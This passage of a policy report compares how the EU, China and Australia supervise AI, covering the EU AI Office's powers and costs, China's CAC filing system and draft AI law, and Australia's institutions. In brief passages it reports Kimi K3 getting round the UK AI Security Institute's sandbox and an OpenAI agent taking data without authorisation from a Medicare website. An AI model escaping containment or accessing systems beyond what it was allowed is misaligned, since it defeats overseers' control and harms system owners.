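The third row matters most for accountability. Under the proposal, the Commission would have written the rules for its own inspections and fines, but the adopted law sets them out itself. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, seal records and order access to an AI system. If a company delays cooperating, the Office can charge a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, which is about €1.4 million a day for the company with a turnover of €10 billion. The Office must give a company its preliminary findings before ruling against it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

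The fourth row covers the only real approval power in this system. Some high-risk products need an independent check before sale, and the Office is now responsible for that check when it supervises the product. Designated testing firms must carry out the check on the Commission's behalf, and the developer pays them directly. For now this should concern only certain biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, and the high-risk rules for these systems do not apply until December 2027.

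#### One regulator, two files

In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into the social network X, over sexually explicit images made with its AI tool Grok. From 2 December 2026 the amended AI Act also bans systems that generate such images without the consent of the people shown, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the old division, a national authority might have handled a breach of the AI Act while the Commission handled the platform, but the Commission can now do both.

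The Commission handles both cases, but under the omnibus its officials may use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. X could therefore make the Commission ask twice for the same documents. The rule protects companies from open-ended searches but reduces the benefit of having one regulator.

National authorities have lost some of their ability to act quickly. If an authority suspects that a chatbot under the Office's supervision breaks the rules, it can no longer open its own case against the developer. Instead, it sends the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months just to say whether it will act. If the Office later intends to withdraw the product from the authority's country, it must first notify the authority but doesn't need its consent.

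### What the Commission expected to save

The Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. Centralised supervision accounts for only €3.7 million a year, about 1% of the total. The Commission calculated it in three steps:

1. Without the change, ten member states would each need ten specialists and the other 17 would need at least one each, or 117 people.
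2. The Office could do the same work with 55, which is 62 fewer.
3. At €30 an hour, 8 hours a day and 250 days a year, each person costs €60,000, so 62 people cost about €3.7 million.

The first step makes some sense, because a company usually releases a chatbot in all 27 countries at once, and 27 authorities would otherwise examine the same product. The third step is weaker because it assumes an official in Brussels costs the same as one anywhere else in the EU. The proposal's budget table puts extra spending on the Office at €6.8 million in 2027 and €7.3 million in later years. By the Commission's figures, the 117 national specialists would cost €7.0 million.

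The two amounts are not strictly comparable, because the budget may cover more than pay and national specialists would also need software and offices. But taxpayers could easily save nothing. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the savings estimates for the wider package as too simplistic and one-sided, and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings.

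The larger items in the total are not about supervision. About €223 million came from no longer requiring companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, though the adopted law kept a milder version of that requirement. Another €68 million to €204 million came from postponing the rules for high-risk systems until technical standards were ready.

The Commission did no formal impact assessment. It described the changes as technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing. This reasoning is hard to accept because the changes transfer legal powers. National authorities could have kept their powers and shared a laboratory, for example, or each company could have had one lead authority.

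The strongest economic argument for the change is probably that companies would benefit from having a single regulator, but the Commission did not estimate that benefit. If 27 authorities all consulted each other about a product, there would be 351 pairs of authorities in contact, compared with 27 links if the Office were in charge. Even a fraction of those 351 would burden a company that has to give each authority the same answers.

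### Staff, money and workload

The Commission estimated that the new tasks needed 53 full-time posts, 50 for enforcement and three for a programme in which companies can test new products under supervision. The Office was to fill 15 of these from its existing staff, who were already fully occupied according to the proposal, and the other 38 would be new. The Office's total extra spending in 2027 is about a tenth of the British institute's annual budget. The money is for supervising products, which the Office will do in addition to its existing work on models.

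The Commission expected the Office to supervise at least 230 AI systems and up to 100 more inside platforms. That is between six and seven for each enforcement post, not counting the hundreds of smaller systems on those platforms that the Office would also supervise. The Commission warned that the number of systems could be significantly higher, partly because of the spread of AI agents.

*A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for the European Parliament, reports that enforcement capacity was disputed while the omnibus was under debate. In response, the adopted law promises the Office "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure. The Office can cite this promise in budget negotiations, but the promise doesn't guarantee any money. If the Office is short of staff, products and models stay on sale while it works through its cases, because the Act mostly relies on checks after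 release. The effect is similar to default clearance, but with no deadline for the Office to act.

### Late national authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. In November 2025 the Commission listed delays in naming them among the main obstacles to applying it. In July 2026 the recitals of the omnibus, which give its reasons, still cited these delays but did not give the number of countries that were late.

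Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They postponed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. They did so partly because national authorities were late, but the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late too, and European standards organisations produce those, not the 27 governments. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has only gained time.

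At least one member state was nearly certain to miss the deadline. Even if each had an independent 90% chance of meeting it, the chance that all 27 would do so was only about 6%. A late country does not stop the others from enforcing the law, but products can go unchecked there.

The Office, by contrast, sent its first requests about three weeks after its powers began. That supports the claim that a single body acts faster, but the comparison favours the Office, which had existed since 2024 and needed to write to only a few dozen companies. A national authority may have to cover schools, employers and police forces, and its government first had to decide which ministry would run it.

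### Promoter and police officer

The Commission wants to make the EU an "AI continent", and it also enforces the law that restricts AI. Virkkunen's portfolio covers both security and technological sovereignty, which means less dependence on foreign technology. The AI Office has no separate board or director to protect it from these aims. The Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but the Office is part of the Commission, which also makes industrial policy.

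The funding shows how closely the two roles are connected. The Commission planned to pay for the 38 new posts from the Digital Europe Programme because it considered that the changes served the programme's aim of accelerating the development and use of AI in Europe. This funding does not necessarily make officials lenient, but it gives the programme's managers reason to judge the Office by how smoothly products reach the market, and the next budget may depend on their view.

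The bias could make the Office too lenient or too strict, because many of the most advanced models it supervises are American. A Commission that wants European developers to succeed has a reason to be lenient with them and strict with their foreign rivals. Help Net Security describes relations between the Commission and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as already tense. The Jacques Delors Centre has nearly the opposite worry, that looser rules will strengthen the large foreign companies that dominate these markets. There isn't yet enough evidence to tell which way the bias runs, because the Office is not publicly known to have fined anyone and the Commission has not named the recipients of most of its requests.

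The law offers some protection. In cases about products, the Office must publish its decisions with the names of the companies and any penalties, so outsiders can compare how it treats European and American firms. Fines go into the EU's general budget, so the Office has no financial reason to impose them, although it can recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules. Companies can also appeal to the Court of Justice. Someone who thinks the Office has been too lenient has fewer options, since the Office may have nothing to publish if it doesn't open a case.

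A separate agency with its own director would deal with the conflict more directly, as several countries found when they took responsibility for nuclear safety away from the bodies that promoted nuclear power. But it would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists, and it would lose the close link with the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. That link was one of the Commission's reasons for moving supervision to the Office.

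## China: many regulators and a proposal for a single AI office

China requires Chinese companies to pass a state review before they offer a chatbot to the public, which neither the EU nor the United States does. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, conducts the review and is mainly concerned with the content that chatbots produce. Other ministries have powers over industry, research, policing and exports. In 2023 a group of legal scholars proposed a single National AI Office to oversee the whole field, but China has not created one.

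### The internet regulator and the other ministries

The main rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. Seven bodies jointly issued them: the CAC, the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator and the ministries for education, science, industry and public security. The International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence* cites this as a sign of fragmented supervision. However, the CAC alone runs the pre-release review. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission, so it answers to the party leadership as well as to the State Council, China's cabinet.

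The other bodies have powers of their own:

- The industry ministry promotes the AI sector and houses research groups that work on advanced AI.
- The science ministry oversees ethics reviews of research.
- The public security ministry, which runs the police, issued the 2022 rules on AI-generated images, video and voices jointly with the CAC and the industry ministry.
- The commerce ministry controls exports of technology.
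- Financial regulators are drafting AI rules for banks and insurers, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Under these rules, firms would also have to file their use of outside models with the CAC.

The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. A company can train a model and use it internally without CAC review, so the measures leave out much of the pre-release period that worried Anderljung and colleagues.

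### How a service gets its filing number

Chinese officials distinguish filing from registration. Filing is the fuller procedure, for a service that runs on its provider's own model. Registration is for an application that connects to an already filed model. Both duties apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) explain in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that the rules don't define this category, but that in practice it covers every AI service open to the public.

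The best account of the steps is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise. In 2024, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the process.

1. The company reports its algorithm through the CAC's online portal and includes a security self-assessment. This is largely a formality.
2. If the service is generative and open to the public, the company prepares a second file. It contains a longer self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
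3. The company tests the model itself. According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, it needs more than 2,000 questions covering 31 safety risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not.
4. The company gives the provincial CAC office test accounts. Officials try the model, or outside contractors do so for them. If they are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
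5. The national CAC completes the filing and publishes the service's name with a filing number.

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the requirement to complete both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing "dual filing". Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that the algorithm filing takes two to five months or more, the generative AI filing three to six months, and registration two to three months. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* puts the algorithm filing at up to 40 working days, or about eight weeks. By Tech Jacks Solutions' estimates, a company that completes one filing before starting the other needs five to eleven months or more. These are all advisers' estimates, and Bit Wise's lawyers said that the procedure kept changing.

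| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row comes from Bit Wise and the second from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The third comes from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), which warns that the totals do not show how many models or firms there are. The last comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

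The CAC is completing more filings, and may be processing them faster. It completed 446 in 2025, about 37 a month, and 133 in September and October 2026, about 67 a month. In 2024 one of Bit Wise's lawyers said the agency was struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving the full procedure for riskier models. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' compliance costs. Outsiders can't tell how long the queue is, because the CAC publishes only successful filings.

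#### Is it a licence?

Scholars have disagreed about whether companies need approval or only have to file. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that, according to lawyers, many firms now only had to file their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, by contrast, found that officials did not accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model's safety. The interviews support Sheehan on public chatbots, and Pi and colleagues also describe the system as approval before market entry. A company that launches without filing risks a forced takedown, a fine and, in extreme cases, criminal charges. The CAC therefore has approval power, whatever the procedure is called.

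A company can't formally fail, since it can always adjust its model and try again. This also means that an applicant who is stuck has no refusal to appeal. Pi and colleagues add that the testing with local offices has no explicit legal basis. An official who wanted to hold up a company could keep asking for changes.

This review is also narrow. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the testers would focus mainly on content, and the Interim Measures require output to reflect "core socialist values". A model that avoids political topics may still be good at hacking. Pi and colleagues also doubt that officials can verify all the technical detail companies send them.

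The burden on companies is hard to measure. Chinese firms delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Small firms are probably affected most. By November 2025, 3,787 organisations had filed algorithms, and 76% of them had filed only one, so they had to learn the procedure for a single product. Some local governments pay companies to file, and Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) per algorithm. The review has not stopped Chinese companies from competing with American ones, as Kimi K3 showed, but they can also launch abroad while they wait for approval at home.

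### Two measures of 2026

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates it. The policy distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those that an agent may make alone.

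Under its eleventh point, the CAC and the relevant sector regulators jointly decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors and key industries, and can require filing, testing and recalls. For everyday uses such as office work and entertainment, the policy relies on companies' self-assessment, reporting and rules set by platforms. This resembles the supporters' answer to the overlap objection, with a general body alongside sector regulators, but the point does not specify whose decision prevails if they disagree.

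Much of the policy lists things to study and explore. In October, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still concluded that the Chinese regime did not cover agents at all. That may change, because China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

The commerce ministry acted under its own powers in October, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives the thresholds:

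- For models, the controls cover core technology, such as weights and source code, if the model was trained on "important data" and has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training.
- For AI chips, they cover design technology for chips made with 14-nanometre or more advanced techniques, or with advanced packaging.

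A ministry spokesperson gave safety as the reason, citing the risk that hostile groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. The size threshold would cover Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, but it will soon be outdated, since Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The top-ten test adjusts automatically, but a company can't know in advance whether its model will meet it, and a model could apparently become subject to the controls because it ranks among the safest.

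The draft does not cover foreign customers who use a model through an app or website, whereas the American letter of June 2026 cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's models. The draft also exempts open-source technology that is already public. The controls would therefore fall mainly on closed models that a company installs on someone else's computers abroad. The thresholds are still a proposal, but exporters of the listed technologies have had to register their deals since 16 October, including those already under way.

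Suppose a company has trained a model of 3 trillion parameters on important data. To launch a chatbot in China, it files with the CAC. To sell an agent to banks, it needs the CAC and the financial regulators to agree that banks may use agents for that purpose. To install the model in a foreign customer's data centre, it would need a licence from the commerce ministry, and the threshold for requiring one depends partly on the CAC's definition of important data. Each body examines one use of the model, but none is responsible for assessing the model as a whole.

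### The scholars' National AI Office

In May 2023 the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law. That August a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published a complete draft as a reference for legislators. The draft has no official standing. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that follows Chinese technology policy, published a translation as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

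Article 12 makes a National AI Office responsible for "AI development and management". Under later articles, the office would write rules, organise standards and testing, run a warning system for AI risks, handle complaints and investigate violations. In serious cases it could fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue. It would do most of what the British institute, the EU's AI Office and the CAC each do. It would also be responsible for promoting AI, which would give it the same conflict of aims as the European Commission.

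The office would take the lead in writing a "negative list" of products and services that could do serious harm. Anyone who wanted to develop or offer something on the list would need a permit first. The draft sets this timetable for permits:

1. The office has 10 working days for a preliminary review. If papers are missing, it can ask the applicant for them.
2. Once the papers are complete, it has 45 days from accepting the application to grant or refuse the permit. It must give written reasons for a refusal.
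3. If it cannot decide in time, its head can approve an extension of 10 days, and the office must explain the delay to the applicant.

If the 45 days begin when the preliminary review ends, the longest wait is two weeks plus 55 days, or 69 days, well below the three to six months estimated for today's generative AI filing. But the main deadline does not start running until the papers are complete, so the office can delay it by asking for more documents. The draft also has no default clearance and forbids unpermitted work, so an applicant whose decision is late must keep waiting. Superiors can discipline officials who miss the deadline for neglecting their duties.

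The permit requirement goes further than any of the American bills because it applies to research and development as well as release. The applicant must be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. A developer would have to reapply if technical improvements changed the risks, which could mean frequent applications for a model updated every few weeks.

Products outside the list would face lighter requirements than public chatbots do now. Their providers would file within 10 working days after starting the service, and the office would have 30 working days to record a complete filing. How strict the law would be therefore depends on what is on the list, which the draft does not specify.

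### Nine dragons governing water

Mingli Shi, a contributor to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), explains that the drafters want a single AI office to prevent regulatory chaos. Shi illustrates the problem with a Chinese saying about "nine dragons governing water", in which several authorities all claim control over the same thing.

The drafters also made an economic argument. One of them, Wang Jun, said that consumers' distrust was limiting the AI industry's growth and that "clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment". On this view, a company with one rulebook and one list spends less on working out the rules. The argument is plausible, but the draft would also add costs. Providers would have to audit their systems at least every two years, and developers of foundation models would need an independent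 supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer, pointed out that companies would have to reconcile the new duties with overlapping ones under data protection law.

Shi replies to the drafters by pointing to privacy regulation. Respected scholars had called for a new personal data agency for much the same reason, but the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 authorised the CAC to coordinate the work instead. Two years later, the market regulator, the industry ministry, the public security ministry and various sector regulators were still supervising privacy. Shi concludes that a National AI Office would work only if the law gave it concrete powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and limited the authority of the existing bodies.

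The model law meets the first condition but not the second. It gives the office real powers, but Article 12 only requires other departments to cooperate closely "based on their respective responsibilities", which leaves those responsibilities unchanged. Projects that may affect national security would also need a security review under existing national rules, with no appeal. If the seven bodies behind the Interim Measures kept all their powers, the office would be an eighth regulator alongside them.

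The privacy law named a coordinator among existing bodies, so it is good evidence against half-measures but weaker evidence against an office with exclusive powers, which no Chinese law has tried for AI. Qiheng Chen, another contributor, thought that drawing the boundaries would require working out which harms from AI existing laws cannot deal with, a question much like the one Guha and colleagues raise.

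### Other drafts

The CASS team expected to revise its draft in a version 2.0, so the office and permit timetable described here come from the 2023 version and are not settled. Some scholars' drafts in China feed directly into laws, but others have little effect. A CASS team wrote a draft privacy law in 2005, but the effort stalled for years, and little of its text appears in the law that took effect in 2021.

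Seven other experts published a rival draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), in March 2024. The model law creates a new office in its general provisions, but the rival draft names none there and refers instead to the "main oversight departments for AI". The English translation uses the singular in some articles and the plural in others, and the phrase could mean one lead ministry, several ministries or the CAC.

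Those departments would have some unusual powers. For example, if a company running computing infrastructure for AI ran into serious trouble, a provincial department could appoint another operator to take it over. But legislators could adopt this draft without first deciding which ministry should give up which powers.

### Legislation in 2026

China still has no general AI law. It has moved closer to one mostly in official announcements:

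- On 1 January an amended Cybersecurity Law took effect. Its new Article 20 tells the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that it sets no detailed duties but gives later rules a basis in statute.
- In March the annual report of the national legislature's standing committee promised only further research on AI legislation, according to Cao and Jiang (2026), in *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*.
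- On 11 May the State Council published its legislative plan for the year, which promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for AI. None of the 14 bills it planned to submit was an AI law, according to The National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).
- On 27 May Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, repeated the promise to speed up, as reported in Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026).
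- On 6 November the standing committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, among other subjects, but not on AI. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that it did ratify an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

The delay is partly deliberate. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin of Peking University defend making rules for particular sectors first and passing a general law once conditions allow. They want to use court cases, local laws and pilot programmes to find out what works. Their priorities for the next three to five years include moving the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-level legislation, which would give the CAC's present system a stronger legal basis. They do not list a new office, although Zhi works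 at the academy that proposed one.

The Chinese regulators' approach has worked in one sense, since the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had binding rules for chatbots within about nine months of ChatGPT's release. But each new rule strengthens the ministry that wrote it, so a later law creating a single office would have to take more power away from that ministry.

### A network in place of an institute

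The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. It launched in February 2025 at an event alongside an international AI summit in Paris. The most detailed study of it, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government, and that it does not test models itself.

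The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose one of them as the national champion. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Its exact relationship with the government is unclear. It is not a review body, though it may influence the people who would design one.

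Some of its members test models for more than content. Singer and colleagues mention tests of whether a model can advise users on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. The British specialists who test for such dangers cannot stop a release. The Chinese regulator with that power looks mainly at content.

Chinese officials take the wider dangers seriously. Since 2024, a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance has included the possibility of AI escaping human control. On 1 September 2026 a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance about models that break out of their test environments. In August, according to researchers cited by CNA, Kimi K3 got round the sandbox, or sealed test environment, of Britain's AI Security Institute. A filing process focused on content would probably not have revealed that ability. To test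 for it routinely, the CAC or a new office would need people like those in the association's member institutions.

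## Australia: existing regulators, and a committee for the government's own AI

In December 2025 the Australian government decided against a dedicated AI regulator and left AI to existing law and sector regulators, much as Britain had. It funded an AI Safety Institute to advise those regulators and, in June 2026, announced a committee to review the government's own uses of AI. On 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would have an AI safety regulator after all.

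### Ten guardrails, then none

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then industry minister, published a paper proposing mandatory "guardrails", or safeguards, for AI in high-risk settings. It defined high-risk AI, listed ten guardrails and set out three options for making them compulsory, according to AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment and offered businesses a voluntary safety standard.

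A Senate committee backed the third option that November. Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) recommended a new economy-wide law for high-risk uses of AI that would explicitly list general-purpose models as high-risk. The law would then have covered the products least suited to regulation by sector.

Instead, the government published a National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, and ministers said that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks (MLex, *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms*, 2025). Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, thought that business had got what it wanted, while unions had got some recognition of their demand that workers be central to the rollout. *Australia's AI Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Mallesons, noted that the plan did not explicitly rule out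 a later AI law. For now, each regulator would look for and deal with AI harms in its own field.

The main reason was that Australia's laws on privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety apply whatever technology a company uses. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, a Treasury review of consumer law had found that people who buy AI products have the same protections as other buyers, and that only minor points needed clarifying. The plan also had economic aims, including investment in data centres and workforce training.

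In April 2026, about 16 months after the Senate report, the Australian Government (2026) replied and likened AI to other general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The comparison supports the government's position less than it might seem to, because countries that leave electric kettles and hospital scanners to different regulators usually have a regulator for the electricity supply too.

### An institute to advise the regulators

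The government announced the AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, a week before the plan, and placed it in the industry department. It allotted A$29.9 million (about US$19.5 million) to set up the institute. Even if the institute spent all of that in one year, the sum would be less than a quarter of the British institute's annual budget.

The institute's job is to monitor and test AI systems and share what it learns about their abilities and risks. It also advises on where laws need updating and helps regulators coordinate, according to techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*. The government said the institute would be able to ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law, but the plan left enforcement to existing regulators.

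This is the shared laboratory that the argument about scarce experts seems to call for, but it barely existed when the government started to rely on it. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) pointed out in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that it was still recruiting in March 2026. They thought the safety part of the plan amounted to little more than a single bullet point.

Bello y Villarino and Fraser noted that the government had also scrapped a proposed advisory body of AI experts. That left the institute as the main source of specialist advice. In May it signed an agreement with its British counterpart on joint research and staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. For a small institute, this is probably the least expensive way to learn how to test frontier models.

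Campaigners who welcomed the institute worried about its focus. In EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland argued that other parts of government already dealt with current risks and with getting people to use AI. Noetel wanted a leader who specialised in frontier models and had enough standing in Silicon Valley to negotiate access. An institute that must also help every sector regulator with ordinary AI questions has less time for frontier models.

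### The AI Review Committee

On 22 June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the government on its own technology, announced the AI Review Committee. The committee examines only what the government does with AI.

| Member | Post |
|---|---|
| Chris Fechner (chair) | Chief executive, Digital Transformation Agency |
| Kate Conroy | General manager, AI Safety Institute |
| Carly Kind | Privacy Commissioner |
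| Michelle McGuinness | National Cyber Security Coordinator |
| Jo Talbot | Acting deputy commissioner, Australian Public Service Commission |
| Andrew Watson | Deputy commissioner and chief data officer, Australian Taxation Office |

All six members are public officials. The Department of Finance had said that it would choose members only from the public service and that the committee would be fully operational by late 2026, according to iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* (2025). The committee looks cheap to run. iTnews' *DTA seeks federal AI oversight committee lead* reported that the agency was filling eight posts in AI policy, data analysis and training, including one to set up and manage the committee.

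#### One proposal, step by step

Suppose a welfare agency wants to use a model to choose which claims its staff should check for fraud. An error could leave a family without money, so the agency can expect a high risk rating.

1. The agency identifies the risks, plans safeguards and rates the risk that remains. Officials call this the residual risk.
2. If the residual risk is high, the proposal falls within the committee's remit. A use that the agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel does too, whatever its rating.
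3. Before the agency starts using the system, the committee advises it on whether the safeguards and the arrangements for supervising the system are appropriate.
4. The agency decides. The advice does not bind it, and the agency remains responsible for the result.
5. If the system later causes a serious incident, the agency first completes its own response and repairs. The committee can then review that response and pass on the lessons to other agencies.

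The Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI Review Committee* gives no time limit for a review and doesn't mention any specific use of AI that the committee has examined. In June the agency promised terms of reference and meeting reports after the committee's first meeting, which was due later that month. A slow committee would do less harm than a slow licensing office because the committee's advice isn't binding, though an official who has asked for advice may be reluctant to go ahead without it.

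The agency's own risk rating largely determines whether the committee reviews a system. An agency that overestimates its safeguards can rate the fraud model as a medium risk, and the committee may then never see it. The committee's remit before deployment covers only new uses, so an older system would reach the committee only after a serious incident.

There is some reason to doubt the agencies' judgement. Federal agencies must publish statements about how they use AI, but researchers at ADM+S, a university research centre, could find none for 30 bodies that the rule might cover, according to Region (2026), a Canberra news site. The Digital Transformation Agency considers some of the 30 exempt. The national audit office, ANAO, found that the tax office's arrangements for adopting AI, including those for monitoring it, were only partly effective, and made seven recommendations. The tax office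 uses AI to look for signs of non-compliance, among other things, and its chief data officer sits on the committee. Watson's experience is useful, but unless members step aside in such cases, Watson would help review the tax office's own proposals.

New South Wales has a stricter committee. It also only advises, but it includes independent experts, and agencies must refer any system that the state's assessment framework rates as a high or critical risk, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. Independent experts have less reason to go easy on a project than officials reviewing their colleagues' work. The federal government could copy this model without taking responsibility away from its agencies.

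### The state as customer

The committee resembles some proposed bodies for frontier models in that it reviews systems before use and after incidents, and brings scarce experts together. However, it has no testing laboratory of its own and no right to access developers' unreleased models.

It also needs far less legal power. As a customer, the government can decline to buy a system, write conditions into the contract or switch the system off without first getting a court's approval. Ministers could probably make the committee's advice binding on most agencies by issuing an instruction. A government that wants to stop a private company from releasing a model needs a law, and the dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how much trouble an unclear law can cause.

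The subject of the review also differs. The committee would ask whether a fraud model treats claimants fairly and whether staff can correct its mistakes. Those questions matter a great deal because claimants cannot switch to another welfare agency. But the answers would not show whether the underlying model can break into computers. A model could pass all the committee's checks as a tool for drafting letters and still be dangerous when other people use it.

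So the committee is a poor precedent for a frontier model regulator, and people who cite it as evidence that Australia "reviews AI" overstate what it does. It is a better precedent for reviewing the uses of AI that sector regulators oversee. It may help indirectly with frontier models, because officials who carefully examine the government's own AI purchases learn what to ask developers. This effect is likely to be small while the committee only reads agencies' proposals.

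### Did existing law leave gaps?

Government reviews had reached different conclusions before the National AI Plan. The Treasury was satisfied with consumer law. But the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), published five months before the plan, reported that the government consultations that led to the proposed guardrails had shown the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose".

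Both reviews can be right. Consumer law works when a seller supplies a product and the buyer can complain about it, which covers a good deal of AI. It is much less useful when an AI system harms someone who bought nothing, or when a regulator wants to act before the harm occurs.

The academics Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) similarly criticised dropping the guardrails as a "major reversal", though they accepted that avoiding big legal changes fitted the plan's main goal. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported warnings that organisations would remain exposed to the risks of automated decisions, while supporters praised the plan's focus on innovation. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* found a gap in critical infrastructure law, which does not treat running frontier models as a distinct source of risk.

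#### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, four days before the Digital Transformation Agency announced its committee, an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from a public website that reports statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government in September. Albanese called the direct consequences minor, and the information has since become public. But no existing regulator had clear responsibility for the agent, and the new committee reviews only the government's own AI.

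ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Criminal offences usually require that a person acted intentionally or recklessly, which is hard to prove when a company's agent acts against its developer's wishes.

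The breach is strong evidence of a gap in reporting, since ministers learned of an attack on their own website only about three months after it happened. A short law requiring companies to report such incidents could close that gap without a new regulator, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support such a law. The evidence that a regulator would have prevented the breach is weaker. Kwon said OpenAI had since added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model went online when it shouldn't, which suggests that the fault lay in the company's own training process. An Australian inspector would have needed access to that process to notice the fault.

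### The reversal

The change of policy began before ministers knew of the breach. On 15 July, Albanese announced mandatory national AI standards in a speech at the University of Sydney. The same day, the government created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to design the standards and turn them into law. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes mostly economic rules, on copyright and on data centres' use of energy and water. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* concluded that the government now thought AI needed purpose-built regulation. Ministers also said they wanted stronger consumer protection in areas including privacy and workplaces, where the plan had relied on existing laws.

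In response to the breach, the government announced a new safety regulator in November. It could impose penalties on companies that break mandatory safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. The government has not set the penalties, and press reports of the announcement mention no power to forbid a release.

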